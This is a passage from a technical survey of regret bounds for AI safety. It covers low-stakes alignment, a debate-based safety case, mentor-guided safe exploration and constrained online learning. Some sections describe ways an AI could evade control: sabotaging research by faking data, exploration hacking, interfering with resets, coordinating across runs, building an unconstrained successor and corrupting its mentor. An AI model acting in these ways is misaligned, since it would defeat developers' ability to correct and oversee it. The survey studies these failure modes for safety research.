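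A learner that competes with every sequence of experts that switches at most once has a regret bound of about 2,700 here. At least one of these sequences makes no mistakes, so the learner makes at most about 2,700 mistakes on average. But like Hedge, it needs feedback after the change. If training stops at deployment, neither learner's bound covers the rounds that follow.

### Low stakes

Continued training can correct a model only if its mistakes leave the training process intact. Christiano described the harder case, in which the data changes and the model responds by dismantling the mechanism meant to correct it. In *Low-stakes alignment* (2021), he sets this case aside and asks when average performance is enough.

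He argues that low regret is enough in low-stakes situations, where only average behaviour over long periods matters. This requires that AI systems cannot corrupt their training or seize resources from people faster than developers can collect new data and retrain them, so that no small set of decisions can do irreversible harm. When the data changes, a model may do badly for a while, but the total loss while it adjusts is small.

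The formal version uses two quantities. The first, ρ, is the most that any single decision can change expected utility, assuming the AI makes aligned decisions ever after. The second, k, is the delay before retraining, measured in decisions. The goal is for the AI's total utility over T decisions to be within order

ρ × k × √T

of what an aligned model would have achieved.

Suppose an AI makes a million decisions, each of which can gain or lose at most 1 unit of value, and developers can retrain it with a delay of 10 decisions. Ignoring constants, the bound is 10 × 1,000 = 10,000, or 1% of the million units at stake. If a single decision could destroy all million units, ρ would be a million and the bound would be 10 billion. This is 10,000 times the total value at stake, so the bound would guarantee nothing.

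This definition of ρ accounts for traps. Standard regret compares policies inside the trap, where all of them do equally badly. Christiano instead counts all of a decision's later effects toward its loss, so a decision that leads into a trap has a huge loss as soon as the AI makes it. The total shortfall from an aligned model is then the sum of the shortfalls of the individual decisions, and a regret bound on those shortfalls is enough as long as ρ is small.

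The argument that an AI could meet this goal has gaps. Stochastic gradient descent, the usual way to train neural networks, adjusts a model in small steps to reduce its loss. It has a √T regret bound when losses are convex, meaning roughly bowl-shaped, but the losses of neural networks are not convex. Christiano expects similar bounds to hold in practice if the comparator is the best model that training can find, but acknowledges that this argument is heuristic. Also, no one can compute the true utility of a decision whose effects appear only years later, so he aims to match the aligned model in subjective expectation.

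Low stakes alone also don't make an AI safe. Christiano imagines a world with so many safeguards that any big change has to happen in tiny pieces over thousands of days. If people can't understand what the AI is doing, the situation could still deteriorate through a thousand small changes. A regret bound helps only if the training objective counts each small change as a loss. Christiano focuses on low-stakes situations because the main remaining difficulty there is finding a good objective.

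### A safety case built on debate

A safety case is an argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe to use in a particular setting. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) outlines one for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company. It focuses mainly on the danger that the agent sabotages this research, for instance by faking data.

Developers would train the agent through debate. Two AI systems would argue about an answer, a model that imitates human judges would decide which is right, and training would reward the systems based on that decision. Developers hope that honesty is the best strategy for both systems. The safety case rests on four claims.

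1. Training has brought the systems close to their best strategies in the debate.
2. Systems that play this way make mistakes in only a small fraction of cases.
3. Continued training keeps the error rate below a limit, ε, during deployment.
4. An agent with that error rate can't cause an unacceptable outcome.

The third claim addresses Dai's concern that the agent could incur its regret after deployment. Debate continues while the agent works, and the developers retrain it every k steps on the results. If the agent starts to behave differently in its new setting, the same training that made it honest should correct it.

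The fourth claim requires a setting that tolerates errors. Buhl and colleagues place the agent in an offline data centre, where it works on a question for a fixed time, such as 12 hours. The agent then sends out something like a research paper, and the developers reset the data centre. A separately trained version of the model debates the paper several times, and the developers use the paper only if it passes every time.

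The safety case has to show that sabotage would take more bad actions than the agent can take in one run. For example, if a run has 10,000 actions and at most 0.1% of them can be bad, the agent can take at most 10 bad actions, which is too few if sabotage takes 50. The argument fails if one bad action is enough for sabotage.

Buhl and colleagues can't tell where the judges fail, so they treat every remaining error as if a highly competent saboteur had chosen it, rather than assuming the errors are random or harmless. Their limit on the number of errors therefore also covers coordinated errors, which makes it more useful than an ordinary average.

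They also give a version of the argument in terms of regret, with a bound of order

ρk√T + ρε′T,

where ε′ is the error rate that debate training achieves. The first term is Christiano's bound for a perfect training objective. The second is the cost of an imperfect one, and it grows in proportion to the number of decisions. In the earlier example with ρ = 1 and k = 10, an error rate of 0.1% adds only 1,000 to the first term's 10,000 after a million decisions. After 10 billion decisions, the first term is 1 million and the second is 10 million. Regret is therefore no longer sublinear, and a setting that tolerates the errors of one run may not tolerate those of many runs together.

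Resetting the data centre is meant to stop errors from building up across runs, but Buhl and colleagues note that the agent might interfere with the reset. Separate runs might also coordinate without communicating, because the same model would make the decisions in each. Small distortions that the judges don't count as errors could add up too, for example in papers that are misleading but technically true.

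The first two claims also need evidence that nobody can yet supply. A model might deliberately avoid trying certain strategies so that training can't reinforce them, which is known as exploration hacking. Hedge can't do this, because a fixed formula sets its weights. Buhl and colleagues don't yet know how to rule out exploration hacking in a trained model, and they conclude that their argument isn't strong with current techniques. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) argues more broadly that alignment safety cases rarely address adequately how to reduce hazards throughout a system's life. The debate sketch does include training during deployment, but this training could make the agent more capable, so that it needs fewer bad actions to do serious harm.

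The argument doesn't extend to high-stakes settings, where a few errors can cause unacceptable harm. The fourth claim is false there by definition, and the third fails because training can correct an error only after it has happened. Buhl and colleagues suggest generating many candidate actions and applying similar training to them before the agent acts. This could correct some errors before they do damage, but Buhl and colleagues expect it to restore the fourth claim only in part.

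## What changes when the comparator is a trusted mentor?

When a single mistake can be fatal, the learner needs to find out what is safe before it acts, because feedback afterwards comes too late. One way is to ask a mentor, a trusted policy, human or machine, that can act in the learner's place or show what it would do. If one of two doors leads to a trap, a learner that experiments may open the wrong one, but it can avoid this risk by asking a mentor once and taking the door the mentor chooses.

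Ebtekar and Cohen (2026) point out in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* that the mentor only needs to know one safe action in each situation. By contrast, a supervisor who vetoes the learner's actions has to spot every catastrophic one.

In most of the results below, the mentor is also the comparator, so regret measures how far the learner falls behind the mentor. A learner that asks the mentor in every round has no regret of this kind, but it never learns to act alone. These guarantees therefore cover both regret and the number of questions.

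### A mentor who never enters a trap

Kosoy (2019), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, studies environments with finitely many states, where the next state depends only on the current state and action. The learner starts with N hypotheses, one of which is true. Each hypothesis describes both the environment and the behaviour of the mentor, whom Kosoy calls the advisor. In each round, the learner either acts itself or delegates the action to the mentor and watches. The mentor must be "ε-sane", which means that in every state

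- it never takes an action that lowers the best achievable long-term reward, so it never enters a trap, and
- it takes a long-term optimal action with probability greater than ε.

A mentor can meet this condition without being good at the task. If there are ten harmless buttons and one gives the most reward, a mentor who presses buttons at random is ε-sane for any ε below 0.1. An agent that copied this mentor would earn little reward, so Kosoy measures regret against the optimal policy instead.

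The learner works as follows.

1. Start by giving all N hypotheses equal probability.
2. At regular intervals, draw a hypothesis at random according to the current probabilities, and follow a policy that is optimal if it is true.
3. Before each action, check whether the mentor might take that action in this state according to every remaining hypothesis. If so, take it. If not, delegate.
4. Update the probabilities after each round, and discard any hypothesis whose probability falls below a threshold η.

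As long as the true hypothesis remains, the learner takes only actions that the mentor might really have taken. Since the mentor never enters traps, these actions are safe, even if the learner has never seen the mentor take them.

Delegations are rare because each one is informative. The learner typically delegates when the remaining hypotheses differ on whether the mentor might take some action. Hypotheses with a total probability of at least η rule the action out, while others with at least that total probability imply that the mentor takes it more than a fraction ε of the time. Watching the mentor therefore yields information of order ηε on average. The learner's initial uncertainty is ln N, so it delegates about (ln N)/(ηε) times. Raising η reduces the number of delegations but makes the learner more likely to discard the true hypothesis, which would leave it with no protection against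 traps. The probability of discarding the true hypothesis is at most about ηN.

Kosoy discounts future rewards by a factor γ per round, so the learner effectively plans over a horizon of h = 1/(1 − γ) rounds. For long enough horizons and the best choice of η, average regret is at most a constant times

(N⁶ × ln N × (1/ε + A) × (τ + 1) / h)^(1/4),

where A is the number of actions and τ measures how costly a recoverable mistake can be. The number of delegations is of order

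(N⁶ × (ln N)³ × (1/ε + A)³ × h)^(1/4).

A horizon 16 times as long halves the bound on average regret and doubles the number of delegations. If the number of hypotheses doubles, the horizon must be at least 64 times as long to keep the same regret bound.

For instance, with 10 hypotheses, 4 actions, ε = 0.01, τ = 10 and the unspecified constants set to 1, the bound guarantees average regret of 0.1 only at a horizon of about 26 trillion rounds, with around 4 million delegations. The mentor acts in a tiny fraction of the rounds, but the bound is far too loose to be useful for a task of ordinary length.

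### When a learner must keep asking

Kosoy's learner needs a short list of hypotheses that includes the truth. Plaut and colleagues avoid this requirement by assuming that what is safe in one situation is nearly as safe in similar ones. In their 2024 paper, the payoff in each round is the probability of avoiding catastrophe in that round, given that none has happened yet. The product of the payoffs is the probability of avoiding catastrophe altogether. A policy with a payoff of 0.999 in every round has an average payoff within 0.001 of the maximum, but its chance of surviving 10,000 rounds is about 1 in 22,000.

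Regret is the mentor's product of payoffs minus the learner's, both computed on the inputs the learner encounters. The goal is for regret to go to zero as the number of rounds grows. The learner never sees a payoff, and it sees the mentor's action only when it asks.

The assumption about similar situations is called local generalization. Each input is a list of n numbers, such as sensor readings. If the learner takes the mentor's action for one input and uses it on another, its payoff differs from the payoff of the mentor's own action there by at most a constant L times the distance between the inputs. So wherever the mentor switches between two actions, both must be about equally safe.

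Even with this assumption, a learner that asks the mentor for help in a vanishing fraction of rounds can be almost certain to cause a catastrophe. Suppose the inputs are random numbers between 0 and 1, L is 1, and there are a million rounds.

1. The adversary divides the interval into 10,000 equal sections. In each one, it tosses a coin to decide which of two actions is perfectly safe.
2. The other action is also safe at the section's edges, but its risk of catastrophe rises to 1 in 20,000 in the middle. It averages 1 in 40,000.
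3. A learner that asks 1,000 times gets answers for at most 1,000 sections, and these tell it nothing about the other 9,000.
4. In those sections, it faces about 900,000 inputs and guesses wrong on half of them. Its risks add up to 450,000/40,000 = 11.25, so its chance of survival is about e^(−11.25), or 1 in 77,000.

The mentor knows the safe action in every section and survives with certainty.

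The adversary needs too many sections for the learner to ask in each, but not so many that each risk becomes tiny. With 500 sections, the learner could ask once in each, and with a million, even a learner that was always wrong would survive with a probability of about 0.6 or more. If the number of questions grows more slowly than the number of rounds, the adversary can choose a number of sections in between. Plaut and colleagues prove that worst-case regret then tends to 1, the highest possible value.

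In this construction, the mentor's policy could be any pattern of safe actions, so the class of possible mentors becomes more complex as the game gets longer. Plaut and colleagues show that a learner can succeed if it knows a class of policies that contains the mentor's and has finite Littlestone dimension. Finite VC dimension is enough if the adversary can't choose inputs too precisely. The learner runs a version of Hedge on a finite set of policies that approximates the class, and it has two reasons to ask the mentor for help.

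- In a random fraction of rounds, it asks the mentor and lowers the weights of the policies that disagree with the answer.
- In the other rounds, it draws a policy by weight. If the mentor has never chosen the recommended action for a sufficiently similar input, the learner asks instead of acting.

Hedge limits the number of mistakes, and the similarity check limits how much risk each one can add. With one-dimensional inputs and a million rounds, the learner makes about 100 mistakes, each adding at most 0.0001 × L to the risk, for a total of at most about 0.01 × L. The learner asks the mentor about 100,000 times. These figures and those below omit constants and logarithmic factors.

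In n dimensions, regret is of order T^(−1/(2n+1)), and the fraction of rounds in which the learner asks the mentor is of order T^(−1/(4n+2)). Both approach zero as T grows, but very slowly when n is large. With ten-dimensional inputs, the learner asks in about 72% of the first million rounds, and the rate falls to 10% only after 10^42 rounds.

Some assumption like local generalization is necessary. If every departure from the mentor's choice were fatal, the learner would have to avoid every mistake. Plaut and colleagues prove that this is impossible, even when the class is learnable and the adversary can't choose inputs precisely.

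### From avoiding catastrophe to earning reward

An agent can be safe but useless, like a self-driving car that never moves. The 2024 model also evaluates the mentor on the learner's inputs, as standard regret does, rather than on those the mentor would have encountered. *Asking for Help Enables Safety Guarantees Without Sacrificing Effectiveness* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and Russell, 2025) addresses both problems. In its setting, actions change the state of the environment, perhaps irreversibly, and the environment never resets. The paper defines regret as the difference between the mentor's and the learner's expected total rewards when each runs separately for T rounds from the same starting state, which is a form of policy regret.

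Let R be the learner's regret bound for avoiding catastrophe, with payoffs added instead of multiplied. The 2025 theorem bounds regret on rewards by (T + 1) × R. The proof relies on the learner never seeing payoffs. The learner's behaviour therefore doesn't depend on them, and R holds for every payoff function that satisfies local generalization.

1. Let the payoff be the reward. In the states the learner visits, its actions then earn at most R less in total than the mentor's actions would have earned there.
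2. Now let the payoff be the probability that the next state falls in some chosen set. The same bound shows that at any time, the learner is at most R less likely than the mentor to be in that set.
3. Since rewards lie between 0 and 1, being in different states from the mentor costs the learner at most R per round, or T × R in total.

Step 2 is also a safety guarantee. If the mentor never enters a trap, the probability that the learner is in one at any given time is at most R. With one-dimensional states and a million rounds, R is about 0.01, so the learner's total reward is at most about 10,000 less than the mentor's, out of a possible million. With n-dimensional states, regret is of order T^(2n/(2n+1)), and the number of questions is the same as before.

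Plaut and colleagues call this the first sublinear regret guarantee for environments of this general kind. They object that Kosoy's bound doesn't show that average regret falls over time. That is true for a fixed discount factor, because rounds far beyond the horizon hardly count, and the designer has to retune the learner for each longer horizon. But Kosoy's learner competes with the optimal policy and can do much better than its mentor. The learner in the 2025 theorem doesn't use rewards, so it can't find out where its mentor could improve.

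The algorithm also relies on a perfect measure of how similar two states are. Plaut and colleagues compare this to a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs, which nobody knows how to build.

### Abstaining when there is nobody to ask

Giving every AI system a human mentor may become impractical as the number of systems grows, so Liaw and Plaut (2026), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, replace the mentor with the option of doing nothing. In each round, the learner sees an input and either abstains, which gives a reward of 0, or commits to a policy it already has, which gives a reward of at most 1 with no lower limit. The expected reward from committing is positive at the origin, which represents a perfectly familiar input, and changes by at most L per unit of distance. The comparator makes the better choice for every input.

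Many standard algorithms begin by trying every action, which can be disastrous here. Suppose committing gives a reward of 1 − L × (the input's distance from the origin), and the average distance is infinite. A learner that always commits in the first round then has infinite expected regret.

But a cautious learner can fail too. Suppose L is 1, there are 10,000 rounds, and every input is at distance 10,000. In one world, committing always gives 1, and in another it always gives −9,999. A learner that never commits has regret of 10,000 in the first world, and one that commits even once has regret of at least 9,999 in the second. If the two worlds are equally likely, expected regret is at least about 5,000 whatever the learner does.

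If inputs come independently from one fixed distribution, Liaw and Plaut's algorithm has sublinear expected regret. It commits only within a trusted distance of the origin, and only where its evidence doesn't show that committing is harmful. Within a distance of 20, for example, committing can lose at most 20 × L in expectation, so the designer can limit the expected loss from a single experiment. The trusted distance is larger for longer games. The regret bound weakens quickly as the number of dimensions grows, as it does when the agent can ask for help.

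The guarantee also requires that doing nothing is harmless. That may be true of a system that recommends treatments to a doctor, but not of one driving a car at speed.

### Assuming the worst about unprecedented events

The remaining two agents are Bayesian and make no assumption about similarity. Their environments can depend on the entire history, and the agents treat anything unprecedented as potentially disastrous.

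*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an agent with a level of pessimism β between 0 and 1. The agent assigns a probability to each of a countable collection of world-models, one of which must be true. In each round, it collects the most probable models until their total probability exceeds β (0.95, for instance). It then finds the policy with the highest worst-case expected reward across these models.

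The agent decides whether to hand over to its mentor by drawing one world-model and one model of the mentor at random according to their probabilities. It hands over if the mentor's value in that world exceeds the agent's worst-case value by more than a random margin. It also hands over whenever its worst-case value is zero, which represents disaster because real rewards are always at least slightly above zero.

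Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent's value eventually at least matches the mentor's and that the probability of handing control to the mentor tends to zero, but they give no convergence rates. Like asymptotic optimality, both results start from the agent's current position, so they don't rule out that it has already fallen into a trap. A separate theorem provides the safety guarantee.

1. Take any event E that hasn't happened yet and that a program can detect within a chosen limit on time and memory.
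2. The collection includes a model that matches the true world until E happens and then gives zero reward forever.
3. Until E happens, no evidence can tell this model from the truth, so the ratio of their probabilities never changes.
4. With β close enough to 1, the model stays in the agent's worst-case set. Causing E then has a worst-case value of zero, so the agent does something else or hands over.

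If the model in step 2 starts with probability p, the chance that the agent is ever the first to cause E is at most (1 − β)/p. The designer doesn't need to describe E or even think of it.

However, p may be tiny. If p is one in a million, reducing this chance to 1% requires β = 0.99999999. The agent must then consider models it believes are almost certainly false, and some of them may predict disaster whatever it does. In an online summary, also called *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, Cohen writes that a more pessimistic agent needs more observations before it starts acting. He questions how useful an agent would be if it were pessimistic enough to make people confident in its safety.

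More pessimism doesn't make the agent simply copy its mentor, though. In one of Cohen and Hutter's examples, heads gives a reward of 1 and tails gives ½, and the mentor chooses between them by tossing a fair coin. At any level of pessimism β, the agent eventually chooses heads more than half the time.

### Golden Handcuffs

Ebtekar and Cohen get a similar effect without a worst-case calculation. Their agent is a version of AIXI whose prior gives simpler environments more probability. Real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent believes that rewards as low as −L are possible. Once it is regularly getting high rewards, trying something new could raise them only a little but, by the agent's own beliefs, could lower them a lot. The name "Golden Handcuffs" refers to the resulting reluctance to explore.

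A mentor takes over in two situations.

- If the agent's highest achievable expected value is −1 or less, a mentor chooses the next action.
- In round t, with probability t^(−1/3), the agent picks one of its mentors at random and lets it act for (ln t)/(6(1 − γ)) rounds in a row.

The second trigger lets the agent learn from good strategies it would not have tried. The periods of mentor control get longer because a mentor's strategy may take a while to produce good results. After a million rounds, with a discount factor of γ = 0.99, each period lasts about 230 rounds and follows about 100 rounds of independent action. The mentors are then in control about 70% of the time, falling to 26% after a billion rounds and 4% after a trillion.

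The first trigger is much rarer in the long run. Over the agent's whole life, the expected number of rounds in which it fires is at most

L/(1 − γ) × ln(1/w),

where w is the probability the agent initially gives to the true environment. With L = 1,000, γ = 0.99 and w = 2^(−100), that is about 7 million rounds, however long the agent runs.

Ebtekar and Cohen compare the agent's value with that of its best mentor, excluding mentors it picks too rarely. The regret rate they report bounds the number of rounds in which the agent falls short by ε or more. For any fixed ε, this number grows more slowly than T^(2/3+ε). The underlying theorem bounds the sum of squared shortfalls by order T^(2/3) ln T, which implies a weaker bound on the plain sum, of order T^(5/6) up to logarithmic factors. As with the pessimistic agent, the comparison starts from the agent's current position, so safety again needs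 a separate theorem.

That theorem relies on the agent's imagined environments. Some of them behave exactly like the real one until a condition is met, and then give −L forever. If the condition has a short description, such an environment has a substantial probability, and no observation before the condition is met counts against it. When the agent assigns probability q to receiving −L forever, its value is at most 1 − (L + 1)q. With L = 1,000, a q of 0.2% lowers this bound to about −1.

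Suppose the shortest program that detects an event has K bits. If L is at least 2^(K+C), where C is a constant that doesn't depend on the event, the agent never causes the event before a mentor has. Extending this guarantee to events whose shortest detection programs are one bit longer requires doubling L. This doubles the limit on how often the first trigger can fire and roughly quadruples the main L-dependent terms in the bound on squared shortfalls.

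The guarantee covers events that are simple to describe, whether or not they are harmful. The trigger can even fire because the round number has a very short description. The guarantee can also block useful achievements, because if the mentors can't reach some level of performance and a short program can recognise it, the agent won't reach it either.

This result gives rates and allows several mentors, unlike Cohen and Hutter's. Their bound weakens as the true environment gets more complex, but here the penalty needed to rule out an event doesn't depend on that complexity. However, the agent here isn't computable. Cohen and Hutter's approach can be restricted to events that are quick to detect, although the resulting algorithm is still very slow.

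### The four guarantees compared

T is the number of rounds, h is Kosoy's planning horizon, and n is the number of dimensions. The rates omit constants and most logarithmic factors.

| | Comparator | Main assumptions | Regret | Questions or handovers | Safety claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delegative reinforcement learning | Optimal policy | Truth is one of N hypotheses; the mentor is ε-sane in every state | Average of order h^(−1/4) | Order h^(1/4) | Enters no trap while the true hypothesis is on its list |
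| Asking about unfamiliar inputs | Mentor, running separately in the 2025 version | Known, learnable class of mentors; local generalization | Order T^(−1/(2n+1)) for catastrophe, T^(2n/(2n+1)) for reward | Order T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)) | Extra risk of catastrophe, compared with the mentor, tends to zero |
| Pessimistic agent | Mentor, from the agent's current position | Truth and the mentor's policy are in countable classes | Shortfall vanishes, at no known rate | Probability tends to zero | Probably never the first to cause an event that is quick enough to detect |
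| Golden Handcuffs | Best of several mentors, from the agent's current position | Environment is computable | At most order T^(2/3+ε) rounds with a large shortfall | Order T^(2/3) | Never the first to cause a simple event, if L is large enough |

### If the mentor is wrong, slow or out of its depth

Kosoy's learner treats anything the mentor might do as safe. A mentor that takes a fatal action even occasionally is not ε-sane, so the theorem doesn't apply. The learner might then take the fatal action itself, and more often than the mentor does, if that action looks best under its current hypothesis.

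Plaut and colleagues allow a fallible mentor, but the guarantee is then only as good as the mentor. A mentor with a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing a catastrophe in each round has a 90% chance of avoiding one for 10,000 rounds, but only a 1 in 22,000 chance of avoiding one for a million rounds. The learner's regret bound becomes small only after very many rounds, so by the time the learner is nearly as safe as the mentor, matching the mentor may provide little safety. Plaut and colleagues think that high-stakes applications should have a mentor who is almost always safe, and that it may be better to avoid an application if no such mentor exists.

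Agents that respect precedent treat a mentor's mistakes as precedents too. If L is 1,000 times the value needed to rule out some event, the Golden Handcuffs agent can't cause the event's first 36 occurrences, but the guarantee doesn't cover the 37th. If the event is a recognisable catastrophe, the agent still hands over to a mentor as soon as the event first happens, and the mentor can shut the agent down.

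None of the four models includes a delay between asking and getting an answer. Suppose a learner makes 100 decisions a second and has to ask about 100,000 of its first million. The decisions alone would take less than three hours, but a person who needs ten seconds per answer would be busy for more than 11 days. Waiting is harmless in some tasks, but in others the learner would need a safe way to pause, as Liaw and Plaut assume. Golden Handcuffs also requires a mentor to take control at short notice for hundreds of rounds in a row.

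A mentor can also be safe in the situations it normally encounters but unsafe in those the learner creates. Kosoy rules this out by requiring the mentor to be ε-sane in every state. In the 2025 theorem, the learner rarely reaches states that the mentor wouldn't, so the mentor's competence in those states matters less. The precedent-respecting agents are more exposed to this problem, because they can outperform their mentors by going where the mentors wouldn't, and they hand control to them when a situation looks unfamiliar.

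Cohen and Hutter's coin example shows how responsibility can shift. Suppose an observer tests whether the coin is fair. If the mentor made every choice, the observer would probably never become 99% sure that the coin was biased. With the agent involved, the observer is certain to become that sure eventually. But for β close to 1, the agent is very unlikely to make the choice that first takes the observer past 99%. The mentor therefore usually makes that choice, after the agent's choices have brought the observer close. If passing 99% were a catastrophe, it would still have happened even though the agent had respected precedent.

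Several mentors can create the same problem for each other. One driver might go fast but leave long gaps, while another goes slowly but follows closely. Each is safe alone, but the second may be unsafe after taking over from the first at 120 kilometres an hour. Ebtekar and Cohen acknowledge that mentors inherit the effects of other policies' actions, and that it is not yet known how feasible it is for mentors never to cause a bad event. The agent might also build a successor without the same constraints, and a mentor who takes over the original agent may be unable to stop the successor.

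The learner could also influence the mentor. An earlier post by Kosoy, *Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, allows for "corrupt states", in which the learner can no longer get useful information from the mentor's behaviour. A mentor in such a state can still answer every question, so counting questions wouldn't reveal the problem.

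## Can safety be written into the comparator class?

A designer can sometimes express safety as a number with a limit, such as average power use or the share of patients a hospital misdiagnoses, instead of relying on a mentor to show the learner what is safe case by case. The designer can then restrict the comparator class to policies that respect the limit, and measure both the learner's regret against the best policy in this class and its total violation, which adds up how far each action goes over the limit.

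Most work in this area lets an action below the limit cancel an earlier excess. *Online Learning with Sample Path Constraints* (Mannor, Tsitsiklis and Yu, 2009) gives the example of a wireless transmitter that has to get messages through while keeping its average power below a threshold, so saving power later makes up for using too much now. But a factory that poisons a river for 500 days can't make up for it by running extra clean for the next 500, even though its total violation would be zero.

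A safety limit can restrict the comparator class in two ways. A comparator is feasible in every round if it never exceeds the limit, and feasible on average if rounds below the limit make up for any rounds above it over the whole game. The second class contains the first, so its best member does at least as well. However, that member is too strong for a learner to compete with if an adversary chooses the rounds.

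### Why the average-feasible benchmark is out of reach

Mannor and colleagues prove this with a game that has two actions and two kinds of round. Each cell gives the learner's reward, then its violation.

| | Good round | Bad round |
|---|---|---|
| Bold action | 1, −1 | 1, +1 |
| Cautious action | 0, −1 | −1, −1 |

The total violation must not grow in proportion to the number of rounds. Suppose the first 1,000 rounds are all bad, and the learner has to act in them without knowing what will follow. If 1,000 good rounds follow, a policy that is always bold finishes exactly at the limit with a reward of 2,000, which makes it the best comparator. If the bad rounds continue, a learner that is bold more than half the time breaks the limit.

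| Share of bold actions in the 1,000 bad rounds | Violation after 1,000 rounds | Reward after 1,000 good rounds as well | Regret after 2,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 2,000 | 0 |
| ¾ | 500 | 1,500 | 500 |
| ½ | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

The violation after 1,000 rounds and the regret after 2,000 add up to at least 1,000, so one of them is at least 500. The same argument works for any number of rounds, so no learner can keep both sublinear. The adversary in the published proof repeats this pattern forever. It plays bad rounds until the learner has been bold in at most three quarters of all rounds so far, then plays the same number of good ones. At the end of each run of good rounds, the benchmark's average reward is 1 and the learner's is at most 7/8.

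This game relies on the limit applying whenever someone checks. If the learner only had to meet the limit in a final round known in advance, it could exceed it early and make up for that later. But knowing the final round doesn't always help. Suppose a machine may use 1,000 units of fuel over 2,000 rounds. In the first half, each run uses one unit and earns 0.5. In the second half, either every run uses one unit and earns 1 (case A), or every run uses nothing and earns nothing (case B). The best fixed policy runs the machine half the time in case A, earning 750, and all the time in case B, earning 500. A learner that runs it x times in the first half, before it knows which case it faces, earns at most 1,000 − x/2 in case A and x/2 in case B. Its regrets in the two cases sum to at least 250, so one of them is at least 125.

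Mannor and colleagues also find the highest benchmark a learner can reach when there is a single limit. In the bold-or-cautious game, the average-feasible benchmark is 1 per round when at most half the rounds are bad, then falls to 0 as the share of bad rounds rises to 1. The reachable benchmark is 1 minus the share of bad rounds, so it is only 0.5 when half the rounds are bad. In general, the reachable benchmark is the convex hull of the average-feasible one, meaning the highest convex curve that never rises above it. A learner can reach it by forecasting the adversary's next move and choosing the best action that would respect the limit if the forecast were right. The forecasts must be calibrated, so that about 70% of the rounds given a 70% chance of being bad turn out to be bad.

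### When the limit doesn't depend on the adversary

The learner can reach the original benchmark if its actions alone determine the violation. Mahdavi, Jin and Yang (2011), in *Trading Regret for Efficiency*, gave early rates for this case with fixed, known limits. They wanted to avoid finding the nearest permitted action in every round, which can take a lot of computation. Over T rounds, their first algorithm has regret of order T^(1/2) and total violation of order T^(3/4), or about 1,000 and 32,000 after a million rounds, ignoring constants. A stricter version has no total violation but regret of order T^(3/4).

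A simple alternative is to add violations to the loss with a fixed weight and run an ordinary algorithm. Mahdavi and colleagues prove that with online gradient descent, any fixed weight leads to linear regret or linear violation on some sequence. Their own algorithms raise the weight while the learner is over the limit and lower it otherwise.

*Efficient Constrained Regret Minimization* (Mahdavi, Yang and Jin, 2012) applies the same idea to Hedge. An adversary chooses the rewards, while the constrained quantity is random with fixed but unknown averages. With K actions, expected regret is at most 3√(T ln K), and total violation is again of order T^(3/4). *Online Learning with Unknown Constraints* (Sridharan and Yoo, 2024) reports that, for fixed and known limits, Yu and Neely had reduced total violation to a constant by 2020 while keeping regret of order √T.

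### Smaller classes and weaker claims

If the adversary influences the violation, most researchers compare the learner only with actions that are feasible in every round. These actions never build up a violation that must be offset later, so the adversary can't exploit the learner's uncertainty about whether that will be possible.

But the smaller class can be much less demanding. In the 2,000-round version of the bold-or-cautious game, the only fixed action that never breaks the limit is the cautious one, which totals −1,000. A policy that chooses between the two actions by tossing a fair coin respects the limit in expectation in every round, but it earns only 500, compared with 2,000 for the average-feasible benchmark.

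*Cautious regret minimization* (Liakopoulos, Destounis and colleagues, 2019) defines a class in between, whose members must meet the budget over every window of K rounds. With K = 1, they must meet it in every round, and longer windows allow more borrowing.

The class of actions that are feasible in every round can also be empty. If a driver has two roads to choose from, and one is closed in June and the other in July, neither is open throughout, even though the driver can always use one of them. Bechavod, Lu and Roth (2025), in *Dynamic Regret Bounds for Online Omniprediction with Long Term Constraints*, therefore let comparators switch actions, as long as each action is feasible when they use it. In their setting, a forecaster publishes one prediction per round for many decision makers with different goals and limits. Each decision maker picks the action with the highest predicted utility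 among those predicted to be feasible.

The forecasts only need to be right on average over two kinds of rounds: those in which a decision maker takes a given action, and those in which the forecast rules a given action out. The first condition limits violations. Every chosen action has a predicted violation of zero or less, so its actual total over the rounds in which someone takes it can't be far above zero. The second condition ensures that the forecasts rarely rule out a comparator's action by mistake.

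If the comparator doesn't switch and stays below each limit by a margin of order T^(−1/4), regret and violation over T rounds are both of order √T, up to logarithmic factors. For a million rounds, that margin is about 0.03. Without a margin, regret and violation both rise to order T^(2/3). For a comparator that switches, Bechavod and colleagues add up the regret over the stretches between switches, so the guarantee is useful only if switches are rare.

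A learner can also keep the average-feasible benchmark and aim for only a fraction of it. Castiglioni, Celli and colleagues (2022), in *A Unifying Framework for Online Optimization with Long-Term Constraints*, guarantee a reward of at least

ρ/(1 + ρ) × (benchmark's reward) − a term of order √T,

with total violation of order √T, up to logarithmic factors. Here ρ is the margin by which some strategy stays below the limits. It is at most 1, so the guarantee never covers more than half the benchmark. With ρ = 0.1, it covers only 9%.

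In the fuel example, idling uses half a unit less than the average allowance, so ρ is 0.5 and the fraction is a third. The learner is therefore guaranteed 250 of the 750 in the first case and 167 of the 500 in the second, minus the √T term. A learner that ran the machine 750 times in the first half could earn 625 and 375 in these cases, so the general guarantee is quite pessimistic here.

Castiglioni and colleagues' algorithm first balances reward against violation, then switches to safe decisions if the violation gets too high. When rewards and limits come from a fixed distribution, it never needs to switch, and it earns the whole benchmark minus a term of order √T if ρ is a constant.

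### The adversary's advantage comes from the order

In *Online Learning in the Random Order Model* (Bernasconi, Celli and colleagues, 2025), an adversary chooses every round's rewards and costs, and the rounds are then shuffled at random. In this setting, the learner can achieve regret of order √T, up to logarithmic factors, against the average-feasible benchmark without ever exceeding its budget. It needs a known action that costs nothing, so that it can stop spending when the budget runs out.

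The bold-or-cautious game shows why shuffling helps. If 1,000 good and 1,000 bad rounds come in random order, an always-bold learner's violation halfway through is typically about 22, compared with 1,000 if all the bad rounds come first. Shuffling makes early rounds representative of later ones, so the learner can trust what it has seen.

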